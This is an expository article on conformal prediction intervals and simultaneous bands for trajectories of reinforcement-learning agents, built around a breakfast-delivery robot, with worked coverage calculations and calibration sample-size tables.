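# Conformal prediction for trajectories: statistical guarantees for delegating a task to an autonomous system

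## What an operator wants to know before delegating, and how conformal prediction bounds a single number

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a prediction. The user takes a predictor's errors on past cases and calculates from them a set of values, usually an interval, that contains the next outcome with a probability chosen beforehand, such as 90%. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) attribute the method's appeal to machine learning, because modern predictors are hard to analyse mathematically and conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data without any analysis of the predictor. The method was first used for single outputs, either a class label or a number. Later work extended it to whole curves, and so to the course of a task that a machine performs on its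 own.

*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) introduces that last use with a robot that walks across a university campus to the cafeteria, picks up breakfast and brings it back to its owner's room. The robot learned the task by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with numerical rewards. Whether it succeeds depends on the weather, the battery charge, the time of day and any obstacles in its path. The owner must decide whether to press GO without knowing how the trip will turn out.

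Dietterich and Hostetler point out that most research on trustworthy AI explains a system's behavior after the fact. Knowing why the robot got stuck behind the library may help whoever repairs it, but an operator deciding whether to delegate a task needs a prediction before the run starts, and some reason to believe it.

Such a statement can be made exact by modeling the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, which includes the robot's position, its remaining charge and the locations of obstacles. The robot takes an action and receives a reward, a number that can be low or negative when things go badly. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The robot chooses its actions by a rule called its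 policy. The basic guarantee assumes a fixed policy, meaning that the robot has finished learning and follows the same rule in every run. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of a set number of steps.

The outcome of a run depends on chance in two ways. The starting state varies from morning to morning, and Dietterich and Hostetler treat it as a draw from a distribution, P₀, over the starting states the robot might face when its owner sends it out. Two runs from the same starting state can also differ, since a door may be shut or a crowd may be in the way. The probability in the guarantee is taken over both sources of chance.

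### One run, not the average run

Reinforcement learning already had a standard measure of how well a policy does from a given state, the value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards. Even-Dar and colleagues derived a confidence interval for it in 2003. But an expected value is an average over many runs, so a confidence interval for it doesn't bound the result of the single run the owner is about to start.

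A confidence interval for the average can differ greatly from an interval for the next run. Suppose that nine deliveries in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 60, because the robot has to wait for someone to open a door. The average is 15 minutes. After 900 recorded runs, a 95% confidence interval for that average would stretch from about 14 to 16 minutes, even though no delivery takes that amount of time, and more runs would shrink it further. An interval for the next run, called a prediction interval, has to include the 60-minute outcome to hold with 95% probability, and no amount of data will shrink it below the real spread of the runs. Dietterich and Hostetler want a prediction interval, which bounds what the system will actually do.

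Distributional reinforcement learning comes closer than the value function to telling an operator what to expect from a single run. Its methods model the whole distribution of future reward, which gives an interval between, for example, the 5% and 95% quantiles (the values below which 5% and 95% of outcomes fall). But those quantiles are estimates, and Dietterich and Hostetler object that the interval is therefore not guaranteed to contain the next run's reward 90% of the time. Conformal prediction provides that guarantee.

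### From past errors to an interval

The simplest thing the owner could ask about is Y, the number of minutes until breakfast arrives. A limit for every moment of the run uses the same argument with some extra steps. The owner has recorded runs, all under the same policy, each with its starting state X and delivery time Y. Split conformal prediction, the version that Dietterich and Hostetler build on, works as follows.

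1. Divide the recorded runs at random into a training set and a calibration set. On the training set, fit a predictor f that turns a starting state into a predicted delivery time. A linear regression will do, or a neural network, or a poor guess.
2. For each of the N runs in the calibration set, compute a nonconformity score, a single number saying how far the run lies from what f predicted. The usual choice is the absolute error, |Y − f(X)|.
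3. Choose an error level δ, the permitted probability that the new run falls outside the interval. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1−δ)(N+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For today's starting state x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Say the owner keeps N = 99 runs for calibration and accepts δ = 0.1. Then k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, and q is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 6 minutes and f predicts 24 minutes for this morning, the interval runs from 18 to 30 minutes. Its coverage, the probability that the actual delivery time lies inside, is 90%.

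Only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every error would leave the same run in 90th place and give the same interval, and Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) note in *Conformal Prediction* that this holds for any such change of scale. The nine largest errors could be seven minutes or three hours without changing q, so the owner learns from the interval how rare the bad mornings are, but not how late breakfast will be on them. An owner who minds late deliveries but not early ones can use the signed error Y − f(X) as the score, which gives an upper limit f(x) + q and no lower limit.

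The idea dates from *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper that later went online (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013). The paper attached a degree of confidence to the output of a support-vector machine (a type of classifier) by trying each possible label for the new example and measuring how unusual the labelled example looked among the old ones. Refitting the model for every candidate value takes a lot of computation. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues described the split version, which fits the model only once but leaves less data for training it.

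### Why the interval contains the new run

The proof needs one assumption and some counting. We give the new run a score too, S = |Y − f(X)|. We can't compute S before the run, because Y is still unknown, but the interval contains Y exactly when S ≤ q. We assume for now that S and the N calibration scores are all different. Then S has a rank among these N + 1 numbers, from 1 for the smallest to N + 1 for the largest.

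Random variables are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, all (N+1)! orderings are equally likely. The new score has any given rank in N! of those orderings, so each rank has probability N!/(N+1)! = 1/(N+1). The probability that S has rank k or lower is therefore k/(N+1). Since k is (1−δ)(N+1) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − δ.

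The rank of S is its position among all N + 1 scores, while q is the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores. If S has rank k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so q lies above it. If S has a rank higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q is one of them. Hence S ≤ q exactly when the rank of S is at most k, and the coverage is k/(N+1).

Dietterich and Hostetler give the simplest form of the argument, which uses plain numbers and no predictor. They take the k-th smallest of N past values as an upper limit for the next value. They trace the observation about ranks to a 1993 book by Geisser, published before conformal prediction had a name. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds even if the delivery times have two peaks or a long tail.

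For the scores to be exchangeable, the calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable with one another, and the same function must compute every score. This is why the calibration runs are kept out of the fitting. A predictor usually does better on the runs it was fitted to than on a new one, so its errors on the training runs tend to be too small, and a q computed from them would be too small as well. An engineer makes the same mistake, less obviously, by adjusting f to reduce the calibration errors and then computing q from the same runs.

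Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are cards from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Another example is a robot from a factory batch in which some units have a weak motor, when the owner doesn't know whether this robot is one of them. Its delivery times are not independent, because a few slow runs raise the probability that the motor is weak and that later runs will also be slow. But for a given motor, the times are independent draws from one distribution, and a mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, a standard fact that Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate with a small numerical example. The guarantee therefore holds for this robot if the same robot made the calibration runs. It can fail if all the calibration runs took place in June and the owner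 presses GO in January.

Dietterich and Hostetler draw each starting state independently from P₀ and run the same fixed policy from it. The trajectories are therefore independent and identically distributed, which implies exchangeability, the weaker condition that the proof needs.

The rank argument also gives a second description of the interval, closer to the 1998 version. The conformal p-value of a candidate delivery time y is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the score y would have, and the added one in the numerator counts the new run itself. The prediction set consists of every y whose p-value exceeds δ. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, the set excludes a candidate when nine or fewer calibration errors are at least as large as its own, which happens exactly when its error exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error.

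### The exact coverage, and the fewest runs that will do

When ties have probability zero, as with scores measured on a continuous scale, the coverage is known exactly. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, write it as

1 − ⌊(N+1)δ⌋/(N+1),

where the brackets now mean rounding down. This is k/(N+1) in another form. They prove it in a paper about curves but note that it applies equally to single numbers, and they show that it always lies below 1 − δ + 1/(N+1). With N = 99 and δ = 0.1, (N+1)δ is 10 and the coverage is 1 − 10/100, exactly 90%. The same happens whenever (N+1)δ is a whole number, as it is for N = 9 or N = 19. For any other N the coverage overshoots a little, because no whole-numbered position hits 90% exactly.

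The table gives the exact coverage for δ = 0.1. Its last column shows the effect of omitting the "+1" and taking position ⌈0.9N⌉, the ordinary 90% quantile of the calibration errors.

| Calibration runs N | Position k | Exact coverage | Coverage without the "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| 99 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
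| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.01% | 89.9% |

The correction hardly matters with a thousand runs, but with ten it reduces the miss rate from two runs in eleven to one in eleven. In *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, a lecture at Oxford, Paoletti (2025) explains that the new run belongs in the list of scores, but its score is unknown, so the method enters it as infinity, the worst possible value, and takes the quantile of the longer list.

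The same correction sets a minimum for N. If δ is smaller than 1/(N+1), then k is N + 1, but the list has only N scores. To keep the guarantee, q must then be infinite, which makes the interval the whole number line. Avoiding this requires δ ≥ 1/(N+1), which means at least 9 calibration runs for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At the minimum N, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single unusual run can set the interval's width for every later morning.

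The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. If the score can take only a few values, as when the owner records only success or failure, the coverage is at least k/(N+1) and may be much higher. Zeni and colleagues describe a variant that breaks ties at random and brings the coverage to exactly 1 − δ, though a safety limit that depends partly on chance may be hard to explain to the operator.

The 90% is a probability over the calibration runs, the starting state and the outcome of the new run, all of which were uncertain at the outset. This guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over starting states, so it need not hold for this particular morning. It also does not hold exactly for the 99 runs in the owner's files, since another 99 would have given a slightly different q and coverage somewhat above or below 90%.

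### What a poor predictor costs

The proof uses the predictor f only to compute scores, so the guarantee doesn't require f to be accurate. Suppose a software fault makes f predict a delivery time of zero minutes every morning. Each error then equals the delivery time itself. If the 90th smallest of the 99 delivery times is 38 minutes, q is 38 and the interval runs from −38 to 38 minutes. A new delivery time falls inside it with probability 90%, the same as with the working predictor, whose interval ran from 18 to 30. But the faulty predictor's interval is 76 minutes wide instead of 12, and half of it covers times before the robot has left.

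Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) state in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that a conformal prediction band can be built around any regression estimator. The band keeps the estimator's good large-sample properties if the estimator's assumptions hold, and it has the promised coverage even if they fail. Zeni and colleagues call coverage at the promised level "validity" and small prediction sets "efficiency". Exchangeability guarantees validity, while efficiency depends on the predictor and the score.

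The owner can judge a predictor by the width of its intervals but not by their 90% label, which any predictor would get. An interval of 18 to 30 minutes is narrow enough to plan a morning around, whereas "at most 38 minutes" could have come from a list of past delivery times without any model. The owner can't tell from the width alone why an interval is wide. The predictor may be bad, the calibration set may be close to the minimum size, or the robot's delivery times may really be that erratic. A better model would help in the first case and more data in the second, but neither would help in the third.

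The interval f(x) ± q has the same width for every starting state, even when f is a good predictor. It is as wide on a clear morning with a full battery as in a snowstorm with a low battery, though f very likely makes larger errors in the snow.

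## Specifying the behaviour and collecting enough trajectories

A bound on the delivery time covers only when the robot arrives. A robot that arrives after 24 minutes may have spent ten of them stuck at the foot of a staircase, or may come home with 3% of its charge left, yet an uneventful run could have the same delivery time. So before collecting any data, the owner has to decide what to record at each time step.

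Dietterich and Hostetler write this decision as a behaviour function, b_t(τ), which takes a trajectory τ and returns one real number for time step t. The numbers for all H steps of a run form its behaviour vector, b = (b₁, …, b_H). The function may use all or part of the trajectory, so the operator can choose any quantity that can be measured at every step. In the breakfast example, b_t could be the reward at step t, with a large negative value when the robot runs into trouble and +1 at the last step for a successful delivery. If the method gives a lower limit on b_t of at least 0 at every step and at least 1 at the last, then with probability 1 − δ the robot avoids trouble and delivers breakfast.

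### What to measure

*Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, a set of slides on the method by Dietterich and Hostetler, lists four choices: the immediate reward, the cumulative reward so far, the future reward (often called the reward-to-go) and some aspect of the state. The table calculates them for an invented five-leg trip. The reward for each leg is minus the number of minutes it takes, and the robot waits at a closed door during the third leg.

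| Behaviour | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Leg 3 | Leg 4 | Leg 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −2 | −2 | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Cumulative reward | −2 | −4 | −13 | −15 | −17 |
| Reward-to-go | −17 | −15 | −13 | −4 | −2 |
| Battery charge (%) | 92 | 84 | 80 | 72 | 64 |

The immediate reward shows where the delay occurred, but adding up the limits for each leg overstates the likely total delay. If a door might be closed on any leg, each of the five legs needs a limit that allows for a nine-minute wait. Together, these limits allow for 45 minutes of waiting, although very few runs encounter five closed doors.

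The last entry of the cumulative reward gives the total, and Dietterich and Hostetler use the cumulative reward in both of their experiments. One experiment is about controlling tamarisk, an invasive tree, along a river. All its rewards are negative, so the cumulative reward measures the money spent and damage suffered so far, and a manager can see roughly when it should level off. But one early delay lowers every later entry, which makes trouble late in the run harder to spot.

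The reward-to-go at each step is the reward still to come, so the first entry is the total for the run. Its expected value at each step is the value function, which makes it a good choice for someone who is used to value functions but wants a bound on the actual result. However, an operator can compute it only after the run ends. The cumulative reward or a state variable is better for an operator who also wants to compare a run in progress with its predicted limits.

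A state variable is the better choice when the operator worries about something that the reward does not measure. For example, if the designers never penalised a low battery, the sum of rewards will not show when the battery runs low. Dietterich and Hostetler also allow statistics of the robot's actions, such as how often it has asked for help. The operator can bound several behaviours at once by scoring each run on the worst of them, but this widens the limits for each.

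Often only one direction matters, as with late deliveries or a low battery. A signed error then gives a single limit, with the whole error level δ on the harmful side. With δ = 0.1 and normally distributed errors, the upper limit of a two-sided interval is 1.64 standard deviations above the prediction, while a one-sided limit is only 1.28 above it, or 22% less. Two limits justify the extra width if the quantity can be harmful in both directions, like speed in traffic, or if an unusually good value would be suspicious, as when a robot has used no battery after 20 minutes because it may never have left the room.

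### A band, a margin or a success rate

The operator can use Dietterich and Hostetler's trajectory method to compute a simultaneous band from the behaviour vectors, with limits that hold at every time step at once. An operator who already knows exactly what counts as success can get other guarantees with less work.

One of them bounds a single number that measures how well a run met the requirement. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, expresses the requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form h(z_t) ≥ 0, where z_t is the state at step t, for instance "charge minus 10 is at least zero". The words "and" and "not" combine these statements, and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until"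 specify when they must hold. The owner might require that the charge always stays above 10% and that the robot eventually, within 30 minutes, comes within a metre of the room.

The robustness of a run is a number computed from the formula. For a basic statement, it is h(z_t). "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" changes the sign. A positive result means the run met the requirement, and a larger one means it did so by a wider margin. If the charge never fell below 14% and the robot came within 0.2 metres of the room, the two margins are 4 and 0.8, and the robustness is the smaller of these, 0.8.

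The robustness of 0.8 comes from comparing percentage points with metres. If the owner had measured the charge margin in tens of percentage points, it would have been 0.4 instead of 4, and the battery would have determined the robustness. Anyone who uses robustness therefore has to choose units in which margins of the same size are equally important.

To get a guarantee, Lindemann and colleagues use minus the robustness as the nonconformity score and take the k-th smallest calibration score, C. The robustness of the next run is then at least −C with probability at least 1 − δ. They test this on a simulated cart that a neural network pushes left and right to balance a pole. For 228 steps, the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of its starting area. With δ = 0.05 and 100 calibration runs, the average value of C over 500 repetitions was about −0.113, so the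 next run should keep a margin of about 0.113. That is more than half of the allowance for the angle but only about 2.5% of the allowance for the cart's position. The position can affect the robustness only when the cart is more than 4.3 from the centre.

An even simpler guarantee uses only the number of successful runs, not their margins. If the N runs are independent and s of them met the requirement, a Clopper–Pearson bound gives a lower limit on the success rate at a chosen confidence level. For 90% confidence, the limit is the success rate at which the probability of s or more successes in N runs is 10%. In 99 runs, this limit is about 92% for 95 successes and about 75% for 80.

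The success-rate bound limits how low the probability of meeting a fixed requirement can be, whereas the robustness bound gives the margin achieved with a chosen probability. An operator who has a settled requirement and only needs to know how often the robot meets it should count successes, since this needs no behaviour vector, predictor or choice of units. The robustness bound is worth the additional work if near misses matter, because two policies with 95 successes each can differ a lot in how narrowly they succeeded.

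An operator who has yet to settle the requirement is better off with the band. Anything the band's limits imply is true of every run that stays inside it, so the operator can look at the band before deciding which battery level or total cost matters. The success-rate bound holds only if the requirement is chosen without using the runs in which successes are counted. If the operator tries twenty versions of the requirement on the same 99 runs and reports the one with the best record, the 90% confidence no longer applies. The operator could instead use the fitting runs to choose the requirement and count successes only in the calibration runs.

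This freedom makes the band wider. Its limit on the total cost at the last step is usually looser than a limit computed from the final totals alone, because the band also has to hold at every earlier step. A policy can therefore satisfy a cost requirement with 90% probability even though its 90% band crosses the cost limit.

### Sampling and splitting the runs

The trajectory guarantee assumes n runs of the same fixed policy, each from a fresh and independent draw of the starting state. To save effort, an engineer might start each run where the last one ended, but this makes the runs dependent, because a battery that is low at the end of one trip is low at the start of the next. A developer might also patch the policy after run 200, and the first 200 runs then no longer reflect how the robot behaves. Leaving out the runs in which someone had to rescue the robot is worse, since those runs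 probably have the largest scores, on which the width of the prediction set depends. If a run ends early, its missing steps need values, assigned by a rule that the operator fixes beforehand and also applies to the new run.

Dietterich and Hostetler then split the runs into three separate groups. They use the first l runs to fit a predictor of the behaviour at each time step from the starting state. They use another m runs to estimate how much the prediction errors vary at each step, and rescale the errors accordingly so that a step with erratic values doesn't determine the interval width at every other step. The remaining n − l − m runs are the calibration set, and each contributes one score, its largest rescaled error over time.

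In the formulas, N is the number of runs in this last group only. In the tamarisk experiment, the calibration sets ranged from 250 to 2,000 runs, but the first 100 runs of each were used for scaling, so a set of 250 left 150 scores. At δ = 0.01, the position ⌈0.99 × 151⌉ is 150, so the whole correction came from the worst of those 150 runs.

There is no formula for the best split. More fitting runs improve the predictor and narrow the band, while more calibration runs make the coverage more dependable. If the owner has only a few dozen runs, it makes sense to use a crude predictor that needs little data and save most of the runs for calibration.

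### How far the coverage can stray

Since the 90% is an average over calibration sets, the owner's own set may give 86% or 93% coverage. The probability of such departures can be calculated if the runs are independent and the scores continuous. For each calibration run, the fraction of all possible runs that would score lower is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage for a given calibration set is the k-th smallest of its N fractions, so it follows the distribution Beta(k, N + 1 − k). Lindemann and colleagues give this law in an equivalent form.

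The mean of this distribution is k/(N + 1), the coverage computed earlier. When (N + 1)δ is a whole number, the standard deviation is √(δ(1−δ)/(N+2)). Halving it therefore takes about four times as many runs. For δ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration runs and 0.95 points with 999. Nine owners in ten would get a true coverage between about 85% and 94% with 99 runs, and between 88.4% and 91.5% with 999.

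The third and fourth columns of the table follow from the Beta law for δ = 0.1. The last two columns concern a stricter guarantee, explained below.

| Calibration runs N | Position k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Position for 90% confidence | Average coverage at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 points | 39% | none | – |
| 22 | 21 | 5.8 points | 34% | 22 | 95.7% |
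| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 46% | 94 | 94.0% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | 49% | 912 | 91.2% |

More data brings the coverage closer to 90%, but the chance of falling below 90% rises towards one half. This is expected, because the method aims for 90% on average. Dietterich and Hostetler found the same in a simulation with 1,950 calibration points. Over 100 repetitions, the average coverage at δ = 0.1 was 89.9%, but more than a tenth of the repetitions fell below 90%.

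Falling short by one point hardly matters to someone fetching breakfast, but it matters more when the owner uses the result as a test that the robot has to pass. Suppose the true success rate is 85% and the owner has nine calibration runs. If all nine succeed, the robustness bound at δ = 0.1 is positive, and the owner reads that the robot meets its requirement with probability 90%. Such a robot succeeds nine times in a row 23% of the time. The average guarantee still holds because it also counts the other 77% of calibration sets, in which the bound is negative, but an owner who presses GO only when the bound is positive never acts on those sets.

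### A margin for an unlucky calibration set

For safety-critical uses, Dietterich and Hostetler want coverage of at least 1 − δ in a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. The conformal correction uses the k-th smallest score to estimate the (1−δ)(N+1)/N quantile of the scores. Their modified methods, whose names end in "CI", instead use a 1 − δ upper confidence bound on that quantile. They compute the bound with Nyblom's 1992 method, which interpolates between neighbouring scores in the sorted list.

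They call this a heuristic and support it with an experiment. They drew between 200 and 6,400 values from a distribution with very heavy tails (Student's t with one degree of freedom) and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of sample size and δ, using four values of δ. The ordinary conformal estimate was below the true quantile in about half the trials. The upper bound was at or above the true quantile in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the trials, except for δ = 0.01 with 200 or 400 values.

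The failures occur because all N scores can lie below the true 1 − δ quantile, in which case even the largest is too small a limit. This has probability (1−δ)^N, which is 1.8% for δ = 0.01 and N = 400, so no method that picks one of the scores or interpolates between them can give a large enough limit 99% of the time.

The same reasoning gives an exact alternative to the heuristic. If the operator uses the r-th smallest score as the limit, the coverage is below 1 − δ only when at least r of the N scores lie below the true quantile. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − δ, so the number that do is binomial. The operator takes the smallest r for which

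P(Binomial(N, 1 − δ) ≥ r) ≤ β,

where β is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set. Dietterich and Hostetler in effect set β = δ, but the two risks are separate and the operator can choose them separately. The calculation doesn't need the factor (N+1)/N.

With 99 runs and δ = β = 0.1, r is 94, so the owner uses the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th, and the average coverage rises from 90% to 94%. With 999 runs, the position moves from 900 to 912, and the average coverage rises to 91.2%. How much width this protection adds depends on how far apart the large errors are.

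This correction is the Clopper–Pearson calculation in another form. If the robot must stay within a fixed limit, the 94th smallest of 99 scores is within that limit exactly when at least 94 runs are, and 94 is also the smallest number of successes for which the lower bound on the success rate exceeds 90%. The robustness bound and the success count therefore always give the same result on whether the robot passes.

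Some other corrections are easier to compute but give larger prediction sets than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues describe one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For 999 runs and δ = β = 0.1, it selects position 934, whereas the binomial calculation selects 912. For 99 runs, the level exceeds 1, so the prediction set is infinite. They also mention a version that uses the incomplete beta function, which is harder to write down but which software can compute almost instantly.

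### How many runs to collect

With the smallest calibration set that supports the stricter guarantee, the limit is the largest score. The set's size N must satisfy (1−δ)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1−δ).

| Error level δ | Fewest runs for average coverage 1 − δ | Fewest runs for coverage 1 − δ with confidence 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |

At one breakfast a day, collecting 22 runs takes about three weeks and collecting 459 takes fifteen months. An owner without a simulator can therefore hope for 90% or 95%, but is unlikely to reach 99%.

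These are minimums, and with so few runs the single worst one sets the limit. Dietterich and Hostetler conclude from experiments on two simulated tasks that reasonably tight estimates require at least 500 trajectories, even with the upper confidence bound. The average guarantee holds with far fewer runs, but the intervals may be wider.

Whether 500 is enough depends on δ. With 500 scores and δ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the coverage is 1.3 points, which few operators would worry about. At δ = 0.01 it is 0.44 points, but the permitted miss rate is only 1%, so the actual miss rate could easily be 1.5%. For 99% coverage with 99% confidence, 500 runs barely exceed the minimum of 459, and the limit must still be set at the largest score.

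An operator who doesn't want to fix the number of runs in advance can use a sequential test, which Lindemann and colleagues list among the older methods for verifying success rates. The operator checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way, often early. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this, because its confidence level assumes that the operator chose N beforehand and did not stop after a lucky streak.

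### When many runs have the same score

The Beta law assumes that no two scores are equal. This assumption failed in Dietterich and Hostetler's second experiment, which predicts the course of small battles in the video game StarCraft 2. The reward was +1 for each enemy unit destroyed and −1 for each unit lost, so the cumulative rewards were whole numbers and many runs had identical scores. In several cases the coverage was 0.98, although δ was 0.10 or 0.05.

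Suppose that 85 of 99 scores are 2 or less, twelve are exactly 3 and two are larger. In sorted order, scores 86 to 97 are all 3, so the 90th score (for δ = 0.1) and the 95th (for δ = 0.05) are both 3. A limit of 3 includes all twelve tied runs, which gives a coverage of about 97%. An operator who asked for 90% gets a wider band than necessary and can't narrow it by accepting a slightly higher δ. In StarCraft, the limits for δ = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 were sometimes identical.

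Dietterich and Hostetler solved the problem by adding zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rewards. The ties disappeared and the intervals became tight, except with the smallest data sets. The guarantee then applies, strictly, to the noisy totals. If the noise is independent at each of the 57 steps, its standard deviation in the final total is about 0.4, less than half a unit. This is tolerable in a battle of twenty units but would be less so if the outcome depended on a single unit. Where the system allows it, a finer measure avoids the issue. For example, measuring the damage to each unit would give far fewer ties than counting the units destroyed.

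## Building one band that covers a whole trajectory

After choosing a behaviour and collecting the runs, the owner could apply the delivery-time method to each time step separately. A run of 50 steps would then have 50 intervals, each with 90% coverage. Each interval's guarantee applies only to its own step, even though the intervals look like a band for the whole run when plotted together.

If the errors at the 50 steps were independent, a run would stay inside all 50 intervals with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. If all the intervals failed in the same runs, the probability would be 90%. For real runs, the probability lies between these two values and depends on how strongly the errors at different steps are correlated. Statisticians call coverage at each step taken separately "pointwise" and coverage at every step of the same run "simultaneous".

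More data does not fix a pointwise band's low coverage of whole trajectories. In a simulation by Diquigiovanni and colleagues, a pointwise band ran from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the recorded curves at each moment. With 1,998 recorded curves, it contained 67% of new curves when the curves were smooth waves. When 13 independent random coefficients determined each curve, it contained only 23%, close to 0.9¹³ ≈ 25%. Their conformal bands, explained below, contained about 90% of new curves in both cases, even with only 18 recorded curves.

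### Correcting each interval

The traditional remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error δ equally among the H steps, so each step's interval has error level δ/H. The probability that at least one interval fails is then at most the sum of the separate probabilities, H × δ/H = δ, however the steps are related. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, point out that earlier conformal methods for time series used this correction and produced regions too large for planning a robot's motion.

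The correction also requires many calibration runs. With 50 steps and δ = 0.1, each interval has an error level of 0.002. With N calibration runs, a conformal interval is finite only if its error level is at least 1/(N+1), so the owner needs at least 499 runs, compared with 9 for a bound on a single number. For δ = 0.01, the minimum is 4,999 runs instead of 99. With exactly 499 runs, every interval extends to the largest error at its step, so the band contains all 499 calibration runs at every step, even though a 90% band could leave out 49 of them.

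If the errors are independent, little of this width is wasted, because 50 intervals that each hold 99.8% of the time all hold together 90.5% of the time. But a robot that is four minutes late at step 20 will probably still be about four minutes late at step 21, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all the intervals fail on the same runs, so the band covers 99.8% of runs and is much wider than the owner wanted.

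### One score for the whole run

The alternative is to apply conformal prediction once, to a number that describes the whole run. Let g_t be the predicted behaviour at step t, for instance the average over the training runs. The score is the run's largest deviation from this prediction:

R = max_t |b_t − g_t|.

Each calibration run gives one score, however many steps it has. The runs are exchangeable, even though the steps within a run are not, so the rank argument for single numbers applies unchanged. Let q again be the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(1−δ)(N+1)⌉. The new run's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

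The largest number in a list is at most q exactly when every number in the list is at most q. So R ≤ q is the same condition as

g_t − q ≤ b_t ≤ g_t + q for every step t.

These limits form the band, which has exactly the same coverage as the score. Nine calibration runs are enough for δ = 0.1, regardless of the number of steps in a run.

Diquigiovanni and colleagues derive this band for functions of continuous time, with the supremum in place of the maximum. They also prove that it contains the band made of separate conformal intervals. A run's error at any one step can't exceed its largest error, so the k-th smallest error at that step can't exceed the k-th smallest score. The simultaneous band therefore covers each step more often than the owner asked for. In one of their examples, a band with a 90% guarantee for the whole curve covered about 98% of new curves at any given moment.

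### Why the set should be a band

Some scores produce prediction sets whose limits an operator can't read from a plot. The sum of the squared deviations, for example, gives a ball around the predicted trajectory. Diquigiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two moments. One set allows every pair of values in the square from 0 to 1, while another allows only the pairs in the largest disc that fits inside that square. Both allow any value between 0 and 1 at either moment, so they look identical on a plot against time. But under the disc, a trajectory that reaches 1 at the first moment must be at 0.5 at the second. The square is a band, so it includes every trajectory that stays between the two lines on the plot.

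An operator could use the outline of the ball as a band. The guarantee would still hold, but the band would contain far more than the ball. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, while a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of the box around it.

### Describing a curve by a few coefficients

Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013) built the first conformal bands for curves with a different score, in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*. They considered using the largest absolute value of a curve but rejected it because the resulting band is usually too wide to be useful. That score does not centre the band on a predicted curve, and it gives the band the same width at every moment, but both faults can be repaired.

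One method represents each curve as a weighted sum of basic shapes and keeps only the first few weights. The shapes can be sine waves or functional principal components, which are the shapes that account for most of the variation among the training curves. The method uses half the data to estimate the probability density of the weights with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell-shaped distributions. A curve's score is the density at its weights, so a low score marks an unusual curve. The prediction set contains all weights whose density is above a threshold taken from the low end of the calibration scores, and the band at time t consists of the values that these weights can produce at that time.

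The permitted weights can form separate clusters, in which case the band has several parts. Lei and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 voltage recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, with two weights per curve and three components in the mixture. The three-part band contained 916 of the projected recordings, although this count includes the recordings used to build it. A delivery robot might need two bands, one for mornings when a door is open and one for when it is shut. A single band would include all the values in between, even if no run took them.

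However, the guarantee applies to the projected curve, not the original. If the projection represents the robot's usual progress as a weighted sum of two smooth shapes, a brief swerve into the road hardly changes either weight, so the projected curve barely shows it. An operator who worries about brief events needs a score that uses every time step.

Lei and colleagues' second score does use the complete curve, and is based on how many training curves lie close to it. They use it to find typical curves, anomalies and clusters, but it doesn't necessarily give a usable band. If the distance between curves is the average squared difference, the band's limits are infinite, because a curve can rise to any height for an instant and still be close to the others by that measure.

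### Letting the width vary

The band g_t ± q has the same width throughout. The cumulative cost of a run varies little after one step and a lot after fifty, so the late steps determine q and the early limits are much too loose. To correct this, the owner divides the error at each step by a positive scale s_t:

R = max_t |b_t − g_t| / s_t, which gives the band g_t ± q·s_t.

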